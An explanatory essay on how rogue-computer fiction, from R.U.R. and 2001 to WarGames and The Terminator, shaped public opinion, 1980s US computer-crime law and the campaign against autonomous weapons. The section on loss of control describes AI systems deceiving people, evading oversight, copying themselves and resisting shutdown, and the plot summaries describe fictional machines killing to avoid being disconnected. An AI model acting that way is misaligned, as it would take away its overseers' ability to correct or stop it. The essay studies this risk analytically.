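# How the rogue computer of fiction has shaped public and policymaker views of AI risk

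## The rogue computer in fiction and the claims made about its influence

The rogue computer, a machine intelligence that escapes or defies its makers and then turns on them, is a stock figure of science fiction. Playwrights, novelists and film-makers have told versions of the story for more than a century, and HAL 9000 and Skynet have become everyday shorthand for the dangers of artificial intelligence. Politicians, journalists and AI researchers invoke the story when they discuss real systems, but they disagree about whether it misleads people or helps them understand.

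### From *R.U.R.* to *Ex Machina*

The idea of machines taking control is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has destroyed its machines for fear that they would evolve into its masters. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out in a footnote that the machines never take control, but Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, cited the novel when writing about machines that might. So fiction influenced the scientific worry, or at least illustrated it, from early on.

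Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* supplied the revolt and the word "robot". Čapek's Robots are organic creatures that a factory mass-produces as cheap labour. A scientist alters some of them so that they may develop souls, and these Robots refuse to keep serving people and lead a rising that leaves one human alive. Čapek thought the critics had focused on the wrong thing. Jerz's guide to the play, *RUR* (1999), quotes him protesting that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

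The later machines are mostly computers:

- In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and the film of 1970, a computer in charge of the American nuclear arsenal joins up with its Soviet counterpart and rules the world by threat of missile strikes, because its makers told it to prevent war.
- In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, kills most of the crew after two astronauts discuss disconnecting it, because it judges that they would endanger the mission.
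- In *WarGames* (1983), WOPR, a military computer that simulates nuclear wars, nearly starts a real one, because a teenage hacker has asked it for a game and it goes on trying to win.
- In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) and its 1991 sequel, Skynet, a defence network, becomes self-aware and launches a nuclear war because its operators try to switch it off.
- In *The Matrix* (1999), machines that have won a war against humanity keep people asleep in a simulated world, because they use the sleepers' bodies as a source of power.
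- In *Ex Machina* (2014), Ava, a humanoid robot, charms a visiting programmer into opening the doors of a locked research house and kills its inventor, because it wants to get out.

Five features recur, though unevenly.

| Work | A single machine | An awakening | Hostility | Body or weapons | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | No, a workforce | Yes, in the altered Robots | Yes, towards all humans | Bodies | No switch exists; a character burns the formula for making Robots, too late |
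| *Colossus* | Two that merge | Partly; it soon outgrows its design | Kills to enforce obedience | Nuclear missiles | Fails |
| *2001* | Yes | No | Kills to protect the mission | The ship itself | Works, after most of the crew have died |
| *WarGames* | Yes | No | None | Nuclear missiles | Operators dare not try, since the silos would read it as an attack |
| *The Terminator* films | Yes, a network | Yes | Yes, towards all humans | Missiles, then robots | Fails and sets off the war |
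| *The Matrix* | No | Yes, before the story starts | Yes | Both | Fails; humans black out the sky to cut off solar power |
| *Ex Machina* | Mainly one | The question the plot turns on | Kills its maker | A body | Fails |

Only Skynet has all five, which may be one reason it became the shorthand. HAL, Colossus and WOPR do their damage while carrying out jobs people gave them. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers from a London think tank, complains that the public has taken its image from the malevolent machines of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* and largely ignored the subtler ones in *2001* and *Ex Machina*.

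### The real concern

AI researchers use the term "loss of control" for a simpler worry than any of these plots, that an AI system will act against its operators' intentions and they will be unable to stop it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, defines it as AI systems running outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts this definition for emergency planning. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Neither definition mentions a body, a weapon or a machine becoming conscious. The international report also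 lists abilities that would make loss of control possible, such as deceiving people, evading oversight and copying itself to new hardware, and defines them by what a system observably does, without assuming consciousness.

A system can get there without hating anyone, because training can leave it with a goal slightly different from the one its developers meant. In one experiment described in the international report, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) sets out the next step of the argument, which is that an agent that pursues a goal persistently enough will tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these help with almost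 any goal. HAL's reasoning comes close to this, and so does Skynet's when its operators try to shut it down, though Skynet then hunts the survivors.

Loss of control can also be passive, when people hand so many decisions to AI systems that effective oversight becomes impractical. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes how control could be lost gradually through drift and dependency, without any single event marking the loss. None of the seven works above tells that story, although the background of *R.U.R.*, in which Robots do all the work and human births are falling, partly resembles it.

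The strength of the evidence for the active form is still disputed. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They were rating the quality of the evidence, much of which came from artificial settings, not estimating its probability. Far more capable models have appeared since.

### Two claims about the story's effect

The distortion claim is that the archetype leads people to misjudge AI risk. They may fear the wrong thing: Eden holds that the danger lies in a machine's indifference to people, while the films teach audiences to look for malevolence. They may fear too much. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how people argue about AI risk, records the view that a century of robot-takeover fiction has conditioned the public to see a takeover as the logical next step. Or they may dismiss a real danger because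 it sounds like a film. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that policy circles often treat loss of control as close to science fiction. Another version of the claim is that attention to dramatic future scenarios distracts from harms already happening.

The legibility claim is that the archetype helps people grasp an abstract risk quickly and roughly correctly. Menadue (2017), in *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact*, argued that Terminator images gave experts and the public common ground in the debate over autonomous weapons and kept the discussion on real issues. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, argues that history offers very few technological catastrophes on the scale that people fear from AI, so experts and laypeople alike rely on the examples that come most easily to mind (the availability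 heuristic), which are films.

### How a story could change a belief

The simplest way fiction shapes views of AI is by giving people a vocabulary for it. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them in technical subjects, about the future of AI and robots. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting. Roughly a third used a title in place of a description; one, asked to imagine a bad future, answered only "Like the Matrix!" The films also reached people who had not watched them, as one student said: "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Few expected the plots to come true, and most thought the films exaggerated something real. But the students described bad futures vividly and struggled to describe good ones in any detail, so familiar stories may limit what people can picture even when they do not determine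 what people expect.

A story can also set the agenda by influencing which questions people spend time on, even if their opinions don't change. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) applies this kind of thinking to governments, using the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for shared visions of technology that steer institutions' priorities, funding and regulation.

Framing presents an issue that already has people's attention in a way that makes some of its features stand out and others fade. For example, "killer robot" and "autonomous weapon system" can name the same device. Frames can move opinion in either direction. *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) reported that public support for such weapons rose when the survey presented them as more necessary. Priming means bringing an idea to mind just before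 asking a question, to see whether the answer changes. Someone who has just answered questions about Terminator films may think differently about a military drone, at least for the next few minutes.

*Synthetic experiences* (2017), by the political scientists Daniel and Musgrave, argues that absorbed readers build a "synthetic experience" from a story and later draw on it much as they would a memory or a textbook, rather than keeping the facts and discarding the fiction. Because a story can make an unprecedented event feel natural, this experience can influence judgement and even displace factual information. Their main case is Tom Clancy's *Red Storm Rising*, a novel about a conventional war between the Soviet Union and the West. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018) quotes their discussion of it at length. Senator Dan Quayle cited the novel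 as proof of the value of anti-satellite weapons. Ronald Reagan, who also took a close interest in *WarGames*, read it to prepare for his 1986 Reykjavik summit with Mikhail Gorbachev, and recommended it to Margaret Thatcher for its picture of Soviet intentions.

If the theory is right, it should apply well to AI. Most people can compare a war novel with memories and news reports, but hardly anyone has experienced a computer that resisted being switched off.

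### Why influence is hard to prove

A law that followed a hacking film in the early 1980s might have passed without it, because the spread of home computers and modems gave both screenwriters and legislators reason to take up hacking. Officials can also influence films. In *Popular Culture Matters* (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019), Kathleen Brennan cites research showing that the US Defense Department supported more than 800 feature films between 1911 and 2017. A film that seems to have shaped official thinking may therefore have been made with officials' help.

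In the same symposium, David Sylvan disputes the Clancy evidence. He argues that politicians who quoted the novels may have picked them up because they already held the beliefs in them, and that quoting them in a speech doesn't establish which came first. Valerie Hudson adds that each person holds many contradictory stories, and asks how a researcher could tell which ones influenced that person. Daniel and Musgrave concede that any single text probably has a slight effect in the aggregate, but reply that scholars notice only respectable sources of belief, such as briefings and journalism, because people admit to those.

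Surveys that find only a correlation have the same problem. If people who watch many robot films are also more hostile to military robots, the films may have made them hostile, or people who distrust machines may enjoy films in which machines go wrong. A survey experiment avoids this by randomly assigning the wording or material each person sees, so a difference in answers can be attributed to the difference in treatment.

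In Good Authority, Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe a survey of 1,000 Americans in which they asked half the sample about films before asking about autonomous weapons, and the other half afterwards. They also tested the label "killer robots". Neither the label nor asking about films first made a significant difference to the views of the public as a whole. Having seen a great deal of science fiction was correlated with opposition to the weapons, and among the keenest fans the opposition was stronger still when the film questions came first.

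Other experiments have found effects of different sizes. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action but did not reduce their trust in politics. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested something closer to the rogue computer's awakening. Participants answered questions, including one on whether humans risk losing control over AI, before and after reading passages that described AI in more or less human terms. The immediate effects on their opinions were modest.

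Small effects in such studies are hard to interpret because there is no comparison group that hasn't been exposed to these stories. Eight of the students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of the eight had referred to it. An experiment that shows half its participants a picture of a Terminator measures the effect of reminding people of a story they have known since childhood. The results would look much the same whether that long familiarity had a large effect or almost none.

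Nobody can run an experiment to test whether a film influenced a law or a treaty campaign. Carpenter, in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, observes that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and policy but rarely examine it with observational data. She interviewed campaigners and attended their events. Such evidence can show whether the people involved mentioned the film and whether they were already dealing with the problem before it came out. The case for influence is stronger if the measure they adopted contains something that only the film could have suggested.

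## WarGames and American computer security law, 1983 to 1987

*WarGames* is the standard example of a film that changed government policy. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) credits it with an overhaul of computer security at the Defense Department and with the anti-hacking law that grew into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Both claims have some basis, but the film shows two dangers, a boy who gets into a military computer and a computer that tries to start a war, and officials in Washington acted on only the first.

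In WarGames, David Lightman, a bored Seattle schoolboy, uses a stolen password to change his grades on the school's computer. He then sets his home computer to dial every telephone number in a Californian town, hoping to find a games company. One number reaches WOPR, the war-simulation computer at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. WOPR's designer left behind a password, "Joshua", the name of his dead son, and Lightman gets in by guessing it.

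Before Lightman finds the computer, many missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys during a surprise drill, so the military replaces them in the silos with the computer, WOPR. When Lightman asks to play Global Thermonuclear War, WOPR can't tell the game from a real war. It feeds NORAD false reports of a Soviet attack, and when the generals hold back from retaliating, it starts working out the launch codes on its own. It stops only after playing itself at tic-tac-toe and learning that some games have no winner.

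*WarGames* opened in the United States on 3 June 1983. It earned about $80 million there and in Canada, the fifth-highest gross of the year, and received three Oscar nominations. Roger Ebert, quoted in *Computer Chronicles Revisited, Part 7*, saw it as a film about the machine, with the message that one of these "sublimely confident thinking machines" would sooner or later blow everyone up.

### Reagan's question and NSDD-145

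In *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) used interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct how the film reached the White House. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June, the night after it opened. On 8 June he met his national-security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks. He put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he told them the plot. He then asked General John Vessey, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think".

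In Kaplan's account, the question led to a series of memos and studies that ended 15 months later, on 17 September 1984, when Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), a policy on protecting the government's telecommunications and computers.

Other writers have repeated the story without adding much evidence for it. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* is presented as the memories of people who watched the film with Reagan, which would support the Camp David part of the story. It cites Kaplan's book for the White House exchange, as does New America. The evidence for Reagan's question, Vessey's answer and the chain of memos therefore comes from Kaplan.

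An early version of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives in the CIA's files. In a cover note of 7 September 1983, a CIA official wrote that a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite Jimmy Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than 12 weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from a draft by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The official noted that the draft significantly changed the policy's scope by adding "Automated Information Systems", meaning computers.

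This is roughly what one would expect if Kaplan is right. But the official didn't mention the film or give any reason for the rewrite, and there were other possible reasons. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), a report on hearings in the autumn of 1983, records that Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) had criticised Carter's directive for failing to separate the NSA's duties from the Commerce Department's. The final directive, published as the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), gives a technical reason, which is that the old distinction between telecommunications and computing was disappearing.

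Kaplan himself shows that the warning was much older than the film. Vessey had passed Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a former NSA analyst who was the Pentagon's liaison to the agency and later became the directive's main author. Latham could answer within a week because he knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he assumed that other countries could one day do the same to the United States. His friend Willis Ware, who ran the computer science department at the RAND Corporation and sat on the NSA's scientific advisory board, had described the risk in a paper in April 1967. Ware wrote that once several users could reach a computer from unprotected places, anyone with the right skills could get in and move around freely. Kaplan is also the source for the NSA's early knowledge, but Ware gave a similar date at the House hearings, saying that the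 issue had "first surfaced on the professional scene only fifteen years ago".

Ware also helped with the film. Its writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had heard from a hacker friend about programs that dial one number after another, but doubted that the military would leave a computer open to public telephone lines. Ware told them that some officers wanted to work from home at weekends and left a port open. So Reagan was asking the Pentagon about a weakness that one of the NSA's advisers had described to the screenwriters. If Kaplan's account is right, the film brought what specialists had been saying for 16 years to the president's attention. The content of the policy came from people who had held their views since long before 1983.

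### The 414s and the House hearings

Congress also had a real case to consider. The 414s were six hackers from Milwaukee, aged 16 to 22, who named themselves after the city's area code. David Kalat, in *Nervous System*, dates one of their best-known intrusions to the evening of 9 May 1983, almost a month before *WarGames* opened in American cinemas. An employee of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, was working from home when he began to receive messages from a user logged in as "DEMO", who didn't seem to know whose system he was on and wanted to know what games it had.

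On 3 June, the film's opening day, the group got into the network of the Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York with the username "test" and the password "test". They tried to delete the log of their visit and accidentally wiped out payment records, causing about $1,500 of damage. The hospital called the FBI, whose agents planted a Star Trek game on the system, waited for the hackers to come back and play it, and traced the calls to their bedrooms.

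The film could not have inspired intrusions that happened before its release, but the hackers did later refer to it. They had created their own account at Los Alamos to keep getting in, and the House Committee on Science and Technology noted that they named it "Joshua", after the password in the film.

Dan Glickman, a Democrat from Kansas, chaired the hearings on 26 September and 17 and 24 October 1983. The first witness was Neal Patrick of the 414s, then 17, and another witness counted at least 16 video cameras in the room. The subcommittee showed a short clip of *WarGames* to illustrate, according to the report of the House Committee on Science and Technology, how easily an unauthorised user could get into a computer. Patrick testified that many systems still had the passwords printed in their makers' manuals, and that the one that worked at Los Alamos came from a Digital Equipment Corporation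 manual. When a member asked when he had first questioned the ethics of what he was doing, he answered, "Once the FBI knocked at my door."

The most consequential exchange, which did not concern the film, came when Glickman asked Floyd Clarke of the FBI whether intentional unauthorised access to someone else's computer was a crime under current law. "Not necessarily," Clarke replied. An intruder who did no damage and took no information might have committed no federal offence. Jimmy McClary, who ran operational security at Los Alamos, wanted information to have the same legal protection as property. Donn Parker, who studied computer crime at the research institute SRI International, called for explicit federal and state statutes. He also estimated that there were about 600,000 home computers, of which between 120,000 and 180,000 had modems, so the equipment needed to do what Lightman did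 was spreading quickly regardless of the film.

Although the members had watched the clip and the media had focused on hackers, the subcommittee's report found that the greatest threat came from people with authorised access. Ware had told the members that insiders committed the great majority of the computer crimes in SRI's files. The film seems to have helped the subcommittee show what an intrusion looked like, and perhaps draw an audience, but the members took their priorities from the witnesses. This supports the legibility claim and, at least in this case, counts against the distortion claim.

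Congress was considering computer crime legislation before the film opened. The House Committee on the Judiciary held a hearing on a computer crime bill, H.R. 3970, on 23 September 1982, more than eight months before the film's release (*Federal Computer Systems Protection Act*, 1984). In February 1983 Louise Becker of the Congressional Research Service finished a study of computer security, and she later helped with Glickman's hearings and report. Ron Wyden's bill to help small businesses deal with computer crime had its own hearing on 14 July, before Glickman's hearings began (U.S. House of Representatives, *Small Business Computer Crime Prevention Act, H.R. 3075*, 1983). Kalat writes that six bills followed the 1983 hearings. The Los Alamos paper *Attacks on computers* (1984) also counts six House bills in that session, but Wyden's bill and Bill Nelson's H.R. 1092 were both pending before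 Glickman's hearings. Nelson's has the lower number, so it must have been introduced before Wyden's.

### The computer crime laws of 1984 and 1986

The film appears again in the legislative record of the first federal computer crime law. The House passed the bill, sponsored by William Hughes of New Jersey, on 24 July 1984. The committee report includes a statement by a representative of Telenet, a commercial data network, who called *WarGames* a "realistic representation" of a personal computer's automatic dialling and access capabilities. The company's judgement did not extend to WOPR, the film's military computer.

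Congress put computer crime provisions into the Comprehensive Crime Control Act, which became law that October. They made it an offence to get into a computer without authorisation and obtain classified information or the records of banks and credit agencies, or to tamper with information on a government computer. The Senate Committee on the Judiciary explained some years later that law enforcement had until then had to "boot-strap" computer cases onto laws written for other offences, the same gap Clarke had described at the hearings.

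Hughes introduced the second law in April 1986, both chambers passed it by voice vote, and Reagan signed it on 16 October. The U.S. Congress' *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986) first replaces "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the offence concerning financial records, a change that protects people who access a file by mistake. McClary had raised the problem of unintentional trespass in 1983. The act also made it a crime to damage certain computers after breaking in and to traffic in stolen passwords, which the 414s had found on electronic bulletin boards.

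*WarGames* is not needed to explain the content of either act, since witnesses had asked for most of it on the basis of real cases. The film's effect on timing is harder to judge. Between the failure of the 1982 bill and the passage of the 1984 bill, the film came out, the 414s made the news, and many more people acquired modems. A reasonable guess is that the film and the hackers together made a slow-moving subject urgent. Their effects are hard to separate because they were in the news in the same months and the subcommittee presented them side by side. Kaplan's article traces only the directive to Reagan's question, so it does not support New America's stronger claim that the question also led to the anti-hacking law.

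### Congress and the NSA

The directive caused a separate dispute with Congress. It made the Secretary of Defense responsible for carrying out the policy and the director of the NSA its "National Manager", with authority to examine government systems for weaknesses and to approve all security standards. The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, could issue computer standards only with the approval of a steering group under the president's national security adviser. The policy covered military secrets as well as "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security.

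Kaplan writes that this put the NSA in charge of securing all the nation's computers, including those of businesses and individuals. The released text, which has one passage deleted, is narrower. The government was to encourage and advise private companies, and the manager could not examine another department's facilities without its head's approval. But a committee with a secretariat of NSA staff was to identify private systems that mattered to national security, and the law barred the NSA from spying on Americans. The CIA official who wrote the cover note in September 1983 had already called the NSA's new role "controversial".

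Congress's auditors at first responded favorably. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called the directive a positive step, in line with the main thrust of the recommendations of Glickman's subcommittee on sensitive data. The subcommittee had wanted a central office to help agencies protect such data. It had suggested either widening the role of the Defense Department's Computer Security Center or creating a similar civilian body, and Reagan had chosen the military option.

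In October 1986 NSDD-145's steering group issued the *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (NTISS, 1986), which covered such information in federal systems. Congress was by then moving toward a law that shared the directive's aim of better protecting federal computers but put someone else in charge. *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (GAO, 1987), testimony on the bill in February 1987, found that NSDD-145 already addressed much of the bill's underlying purpose.

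The Computer Security Act gave the National Bureau of Standards the job of setting security standards for unclassified federal systems, with technical advice from the NSA. It did not cover classified systems. It also required agencies to train their staff and write security plans. Kaplan credits its passage to Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat and fierce defender of civil liberties who would not let a classified presidential order blur the line between foreign intelligence and domestic computing. Reagan signed the act in January 1988. In July 1990 the White House replaced NSDD-145 with *National Security Directive 42* (1990), which confined the policy to national security systems.

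The film influenced the 1987 act only indirectly, if at all. Reagan's question may have led to a directive that Congress partly reversed in the act because of concerns about the powers of an intelligence agency.

### The half of the film that lawmakers left out

Much of Lightman's side of the plot has a counterpart in the official texts, and WOPR's side has none.

| In the film | In the official texts |
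|---|---|
| A modem dials number after number until a computer answers | The Telenet statement in the 1984 House report |
| Lightman uses a stolen school password | The science committee's section on poor passwords; the 1986 offence of trafficking in passwords |
| WOPR's designer left a way in | The same section, on makers' passwords that nobody had changed |
| Lightman means no harm | The 1983 questions about intent; "intentionally" in the 1986 act |
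| A computer replaces the launch officers | Nothing |
| WOPR can't tell a game from a war | Nothing |
| Nobody can safely switch WOPR off | Nothing |

The released text of NSDD-145, the nine findings of the House Committee on Science and Technology, and the acts of 1984, 1986 and 1987 reflect concern about people breaking into computers, but none of them mentions a computer that tries to launch missiles, as the one in *WarGames* does. The threats in NSDD-145 are foreign governments, terrorists and criminals who might exploit American systems. Each offence in the 1984 and 1986 acts begins with "whoever" and describes a person. The 1987 act deals with standards, training and plans.

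Reagan may have asked about both dangers. He said "something like this" to the country's most senior military officer after a summary of the whole plot, so he could have meant a break-in, a computer that starts a war, or one leading to the other. Kaplan follows the quotation with his own gloss, asking whether someone could break into the most sensitive computers. New America moved that gloss inside the quotation marks, which makes Reagan appear to have asked only about hackers. In Kaplan's account, the answer was about intrusion, which was what Latham knew about.

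It would also have been plausible to read WarGames as a warning about the machine. In November 1979 a training scenario got into NORAD's live warning computers and showed the staff a large Soviet missile attack, which is close to what WOPR does. But launch rules were a matter for the military and the committees that oversee it, while Glickman's subcommittee and Hughes dealt with data and crime. An intruder is also much easier to legislate against, because a court can punish one. These seem better explanations for the focus on intruders than a considered decision that the machine was too fanciful to worry about, and there is no sign in the texts that anyone made such a decision.

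When a computer did cause harm, the people at the hearings looked for the human at fault. Parker's list of major computer crimes includes an airliner crash that killed 257 people, which he blamed on criminal negligence in programming a flight navigation computer. Courts later applied the 1986 act in much the same way. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student whose father had asked Glickman's subcommittee for a clearer definition of computer intrusion, released a program that copied itself across the internet far faster than he had intended. It was a small, real case of software escaping its maker's control, and prosecutors treated it as a break-in. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove only that Morris meant to access the computers, not that he meant to cause damage.

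## The campaign against killer robots

American lawmakers in the 1980s ignored the part of *WarGames* in which a computer takes charge of the missile silos. Thirty years later, a coalition began campaigning for a treaty on something similar, weapons that choose their own targets.

Diplomats call killer robots lethal autonomous weapon systems. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a study of American attitudes to them, defines them as weapons that select and engage targets without further human input after launch. This excludes remotely piloted drones, even those that can fly and land by themselves, because a person still picks the target. The study gives the Israeli Harpy as an example of an autonomous weapon. It searches for enemy radar signals and dives onto the source. Once it has found a matching signal, the people who launched it can no longer stop it.

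Harpy's operators know this when they launch it, and the weapon does what its makers built it to do, so they haven't lost control of it, even if it sounds that way. Most of the campaigners' objections concern weapons that work as designed. They doubt that a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian, and they ask who would answer for the deaths if it can't. A weapon that attacked its own side would be worse, but their case doesn't depend on that happening.

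### How the campaign got its name

In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts who has followed the campaign from the start, disputes critics' frequent suggestion that it grew out of films. In her account, journalists were adding references to *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica*, a television series about a war with robots, to reports on military robots as early as 2007. In 2008 the roboticist Noel Sharkey told reporters he could "see no way" for autonomous robots to tell combatants from non-combatants, as the laws of war require. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scientists and philosophers that Sharkey co-founded, took up the issue in 2009. Its mission statement did not mention science fiction.

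The committee asked established disarmament organisations for help, but they refused because they worried that people would see the issue as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up Hollywood fears. Article 36, the first non-governmental organisation to call for a ban, tried to answer this objection in advance by conceding in its statement that some might dismiss such robots as "science fiction". Human Rights Watch published the report *Losing Humanity* in 2012 and led the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, six years after scientists had first raised the alarm.

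So the films' earliest traceable effect in this case was a delay. This fits one version of the distortion claim, in which serious people avoid a danger because it sounds too much like a film. Other things may have contributed to the delay, since organisations with small budgets turn down many causes and no battlefield use of such a weapon had yet made the news. But the worry about science fiction appears both in what the organisations wrote at the time and in Carpenter's research.

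The campaigners avoided killer-robot imagery for years, then put it in their name. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, explained the thinking to Carpenter with a line from *Game of Thrones*, "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". The reasoning was that everyone would think of the Terminator anyway, so it was better to mention it and then move on to the real weapons. Campaigners also told her that ordinary people would understand "killer robots" immediately. In papers for governments and military lawyers, they wrote about "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control".

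The campaigners tried to keep the rest of their branding away from Hollywood. The logo shows gears and crosshairs, and the mascot is a friendly, unarmed robot called David Wreckham. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, said that the campaign had stated in its first press release that "we're not talking about the Terminator". The campaigners didn't base their argument on films, but they were willing to use them to get attention. The bibliography of Carpenter's later study lists two pieces that Wareham published in 2014, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", on the campaign's own website, and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

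### The charge of scaremongering

Opponents attacked the name even before the launch. Gregory McNeal, writing in Forbes, accused Human Rights Watch of "using scare tactics" to simplify a legally and technologically complex subject, in a passage Carpenter quotes on the blog Duck of Minerva. A technology writer at NBC News asked whether hysteria about a robot apocalypse might hold back machines that could save lives.

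The same charge came up in May 2014, when delegates from 87 countries met in Geneva for the UN's first expert meeting on autonomous weapons. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who favours developing them, said the campaign's position rested on "pathos" and "hype". Nils Melzer, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, began his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised an objective view that did not demonise the weapons. According to Good Authority, no campaigner mentioned *Robocop* or *The Terminator* when arguing on the floor. The speakers who brought up science fiction were trying to discredit the campaign.

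A reader of Carpenter's blog had predicted this a year earlier, commenting that opponents could use comic-book language to belittle a serious issue, and that this was a bigger problem than the risk of frightening people.

The quarrel over the name reflects a broader claim that people dislike these weapons only because films have taught them to. Carpenter (2013) replied in *Beyond Robopocalypticism* that American fiction has plenty of armed robots and that many of them are not part of an uprising, which leaves open why the uprising story dominates the political debate. She suspected that people turn to it because they are already uneasy about machines that kill. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on its policy for autonomous weapons, was less sure. In a passage from his book quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, he wrote that he was "continually struck by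 how much the Terminator films influence debate", and wondered whether people would fear such machines at all if James Cameron had never made the films. The two explanations may both be partly right, and we can't tell how much each contributes by listing robot characters.

### Selva's conundrum and *Slaughterbots*

The military also borrowed language from the film. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", meaning the problem of what happens when a machine with artificial intelligence can kill people. He used the term seriously, because rival powers might build weapons that kill without human approval and the United States had to decide whether to do the same. In 2017 he told senators that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take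 a human life.

In November 2012 the Pentagon issued a directive requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Selva's phrase came more than three years later, so it is not evidence that the film led to the policy. The phrase named an existing problem and got it into newspaper headlines, including one in the New York Times that October.

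In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released their own short film, *Slaughterbots*. It opens with an executive on stage presenting a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at it and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Fictional news reports then show unknown attackers using swarms of these drones to murder politicians and students. Russell then appears as himself and says that the technology already exists. The campaign showed the film to delegates at the UN talks in Geneva, and millions of people watched it online.

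The drones in *Slaughterbots* do exactly what their owners want, and the danger is that anyone can own them. The film is frightening, but it isn't a rogue-computer story, because no machine becomes conscious, disobeys or resists shutdown. The argument that followed was about practical matters. Scharre objected in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that governments were unlikely to mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that defences against them exist, and that terrorists would struggle to get them in those numbers. Russell and three colleagues replied in the same magazine that people should be afraid. Evidence bears on each of these points, which makes this a better argument to have than one about whether robots will hate us. In that respect the film supports the legibility claim.

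The film may also have given a distorted picture of what a treaty could prevent. A treaty among states regulates armies, but the film's victims are killed by anonymous attackers, who would not have signed one. It is doubtful that the film persuaded any government. The United States, Russia and Israel resisted binding rules in 2017 and were still resisting them in 2026.

### What Carpenter learned from the campaigners

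In a 2016 study based on interviews with campaigners and observation of their events, Carpenter concluded that the activism came out of concern about real military robots and the laws of war, not science fiction. Carpenter also found that science fiction made conversation easier between groups that disagreed, such as campaigners, soldiers, engineers and diplomats.

In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, an early sketch of the second conclusion, Carpenter suggested that the silliness of science fiction metaphors calms arguments that might otherwise turn ugly. People who see the stakes very differently can laugh at the same reference, and their shared fondness for it makes them feel part of one group. This matters even if nobody changes position, because negotiations also depend on whether people are willing to go on talking. Carpenter also said that media outlets and independent bloggers did most of the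 science-fiction framing, while the campaign organisations did little of it.

Carpenter's first conclusion rests partly on interviews with people who had just been accused of getting their ideas from the cinema. They had a motive to deny it, and she sympathised with them. But she also had other evidence. The early documents discuss the laws of war, and the organisations' long reluctance to join is hard to reconcile with the idea that films had excited them. The study can't rule out a more diffuse influence. Sharkey's generation of roboticists had known killer machines from fiction all their lives, and a familiar story may make a new weapon easier to notice and to object to. Interviews are a poor way to detect this influence, because people don't remember how they absorbed such familiar ideas.

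Melzer's *Terminator 2* slide was presumably also meant to raise a smile, but Carpenter heard it as a veiled jab at the campaign. A joke that relaxes one delegation may lead another to think the speaker finds the whole subject childish.

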